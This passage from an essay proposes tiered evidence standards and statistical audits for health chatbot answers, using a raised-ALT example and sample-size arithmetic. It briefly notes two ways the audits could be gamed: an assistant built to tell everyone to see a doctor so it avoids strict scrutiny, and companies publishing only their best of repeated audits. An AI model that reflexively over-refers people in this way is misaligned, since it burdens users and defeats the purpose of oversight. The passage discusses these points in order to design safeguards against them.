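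The weakest premise is that AI systems can comply. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 88% of its claims when it was given better instructions. With the original instructions, it made about 2.4 claims per answer. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 74% of answers would have full support for every claim (0.88^2.4), and a rule requiring such support would reject roughly a quarter of answers. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share of rejected answers is probably lower. Many of the failures could also be repaired, because the missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the guideline. However, a second search takes time and money, and any claim that still lacked support would have to be removed or carry a warning.

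Length is a related problem. Randall points out that Google's summary already fills a phone screen, and a quotation for every sentence could push the most important advice out of sight. If the developer hid the quotations behind a button, few people would press it. A sensible compromise is to show quotations only for statements that could change what the reader does.

### One liver result under three standards

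Suppose a 52-year-old man's test result for ALT, a liver enzyme, is 58, and the laboratory's upper limit is 40. He asks a chatbot whether he needs to see a doctor, and it drafts this answer: "A mildly raised ALT is common and can return to normal by itself. You don't need to see a doctor. Repeat the test in six months."

If the only requirement is a working link, the chatbot can send this draft with a link to a hospital's page on liver tests, even though the page doesn't mention waiting six months. A checker would catch an invented page but wouldn't have to check whether a real one supports the draft.

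If every statement needs a supporting source, the software deletes "You don't need to see a doctor" and the six-month wait, because the checker finds no source for either. The man then reads, "A mildly raised ALT is common and can return to normal by itself." This is true and well sourced, but he may still decide to do nothing. If the search had found an old page that recommended waiting six months, that advice would have passed the check too.

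Under the quotation standard, the answer might read: "Ask your doctor to look for the cause, even though the rise is small. A 2024 guideline says: 'Investigate any abnormal result, whatever its size.' Several good studies support this, though they don't settle the question." The guideline is invented, but the British Society of Gastroenterology gave similar advice in 2018. The date would let readers spot outdated advice, and the quotation would make it hard for the AI to change "investigate" to "wait".

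Even this version has a serious gap, because the chatbot hasn't asked whether the man drinks heavily, has started a new medicine or has noticed his eyes turning yellow. Yellow eyes would mean he needs urgent care, and the chatbot can't find out whether he has them by quoting a guideline.

### A standard that depends on the consequences

A tiered standard would ask more of an answer when acting on it could do more harm. One version might look like this:

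| What the reader might do | Example | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a general fact | "The liver makes bile" | A working link to a page that supports it |
| Start, stop or change a treatment | "You can take two tablets" | A quotation, its date, the certainty in plain words and the patients it covers |
| Go without care | "You need not see a doctor" | All of the above, plus questions about facts that could change the advice, a search for contrary evidence, and the symptoms that should prompt a visit |
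| Get emergency help | "Call an ambulance" | No source before the warning appears |

The last row is lenient because waiting for a citation could cost someone their life. The system can add a source afterwards.

Researchers preparing a safety guide for chatbot users have made a similar distinction. Eastwood, a health technology writer, reports that their draft "red lines" include using chatbots for emergencies and for calculating medication doses. Users would have to recognise a dangerous question themselves to follow that guidance, but a tiered standard would make this the developer's responsibility.

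The hardest part is deciding which tier an answer belongs to. The tier should depend on what a reader would probably do after reading the whole answer. Sorting sentences by type would fail, because "your result is within the normal range" looks like a general fact but can lead someone with liver disease to stay at home. Developers could show sample answers to ordinary people and ask whether they would still see a doctor. If many would not, the answer belongs in the strict tier even if it never mentions doctors.

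A developer could also avoid the strict tier by having the assistant tell everyone to see a doctor. Auditors should therefore include people who can safely stay at home and count how many of them the assistant tells to see a doctor.

For the man with the raised ALT, the strict tier would rule out "You don't need to see a doctor", because the chatbot has too little information about him and the guideline suggests otherwise. The chatbot could still reassure him that a small rise is rarely an emergency if he feels well, ask for the missing information, and list the symptoms that would make it one.

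### How many answers an audit needs

An auditor can't check every answer, but a random sample can put a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which for large samples is approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean answers. If the auditor finds a failure, the sample has to be larger:

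| Failures in the sample | Answers needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The auditor must fix the sample size in advance. Adding answers after each failure until the result looks good would give a bad system extra chances to pass. Repeated audits create the same problem. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing 300 answers without a failure, but if the company can commission ten such audits and publish the best, the chance that at least one finds no failures rises to about 40%.

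Fairly good systems can also fail the test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would produce 300 clean answers only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.1% would pass only 74% of the time. To pass reliably, a company needs a system far better than the standard requires, or it has to pay for a larger sample.

Each risk category needs its own 300 answers. If an auditor spread 300 over ten categories, 30 clean answers about chest pain would show only that the failure rate for chest pain was below about 10%. The overall failure rate can also be low even when the rate in one category is high. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT for Clinicians, physician advisers rated 99.6% of responses across nearly 7,000 conversations as safe and accurate, according to HIT Consultant. That implies about 28 failures and an upper bound of around 0.55% on the overall failure rate. But if 300 of the conversations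 had been about urgent symptoms and had included all 28 failures, the failure rate for urgent symptoms would have been over 9%.

The questions also need to be different from one another. When Masanneck and colleagues put each of 130 questions to OpenEvidence four times, it gave the same answer each time, possibly because the system had stored it. Their 520 ratings therefore covered only 130 separate answers. By contrast, PIF reports that when the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, repeated a Google search, it got a different summary from different sources. An auditor should use at least 300 different questions and repeat some of them to measure how much the answers vary.

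Checkers also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of failures, finding none in 300 answers shows only that the true failure rate is below about 1.25%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 375 answers with no failures found.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the category. Suppose one in a hundred of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week is told not to see a doctor. At a 1% failure rate, ChatGPT would wrongly reassure 30,000 people a week. A limit of 0.1% seems more appropriate for the strict tier, and verifying it would take about 3,000 test answers without a failure.

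### Who could run the audits

The AMA's 2025 policy calls for an independent third party, such as a regulator or certifying body, to verify that clinical AI tools can explain their answers. The FDA would be an obvious choice for medical devices, but it has little power over general chatbots. CHAI already has a testing framework, and its *Use Case Work Groups* describes plans for a consumer "nutrition label" for health chatbots, which would be a good place to publish results. But CHAI lists OpenAI and Amazon among the organisations that joined or showed interest in its chatbot group, so someone else should choose the test questions and mark the answers.

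Charities know the diseases they work on well. Staff at The Eve Appeal posed as patients with warning signs of gynaecological cancers in 25 scenarios, and ChatGPT failed to identify ovarian and vulval cancer as possible causes. A test this small can reveal a failure, but even if ChatGPT had answered correctly in all 25 scenarios, the test would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 12%. Charities also have a stake in the result, because six in ten say their web traffic has fallen since Google introduced AI summaries.

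Medical librarians may be best placed to check sources, because finding and comparing documents is their job. In NHS Knowledge and Library Services' *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode*, librarians tested a question from a parent whose son had been in contact with someone with meningitis. The AI summary covered diagnosis and treatment but not what to do after contact. Librarians could check the citations while doctors judge whether the advice was safe. The developer could pay for the audit through a certifying body, as long as the developer didn't choose the auditor.

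Auditors should also publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. CHART, a reporting checklist for studies of chatbot health advice (Huo, 2025), would suit this well. According to UBC Wiki, the checklist covers the chatbot's version, the date and wording of the queries, and the standard used to judge the answers.

For health insurers' AI tools, the AMA wants an audit at least once a year, and another whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change materially. Chatbots need the same rule because they change too often for a yearly audit alone. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, and by July paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. A practical schedule would be a full audit each year, a test of the strict tier before each major release or change to the search system, and automatic link checks every day. At 20 minutes per answer, checking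 3,000 answers for the strict tier would take 1,000 hours. That is a lot of work for a charity, but modest for a company whose physicians have already reviewed 700,000 responses.
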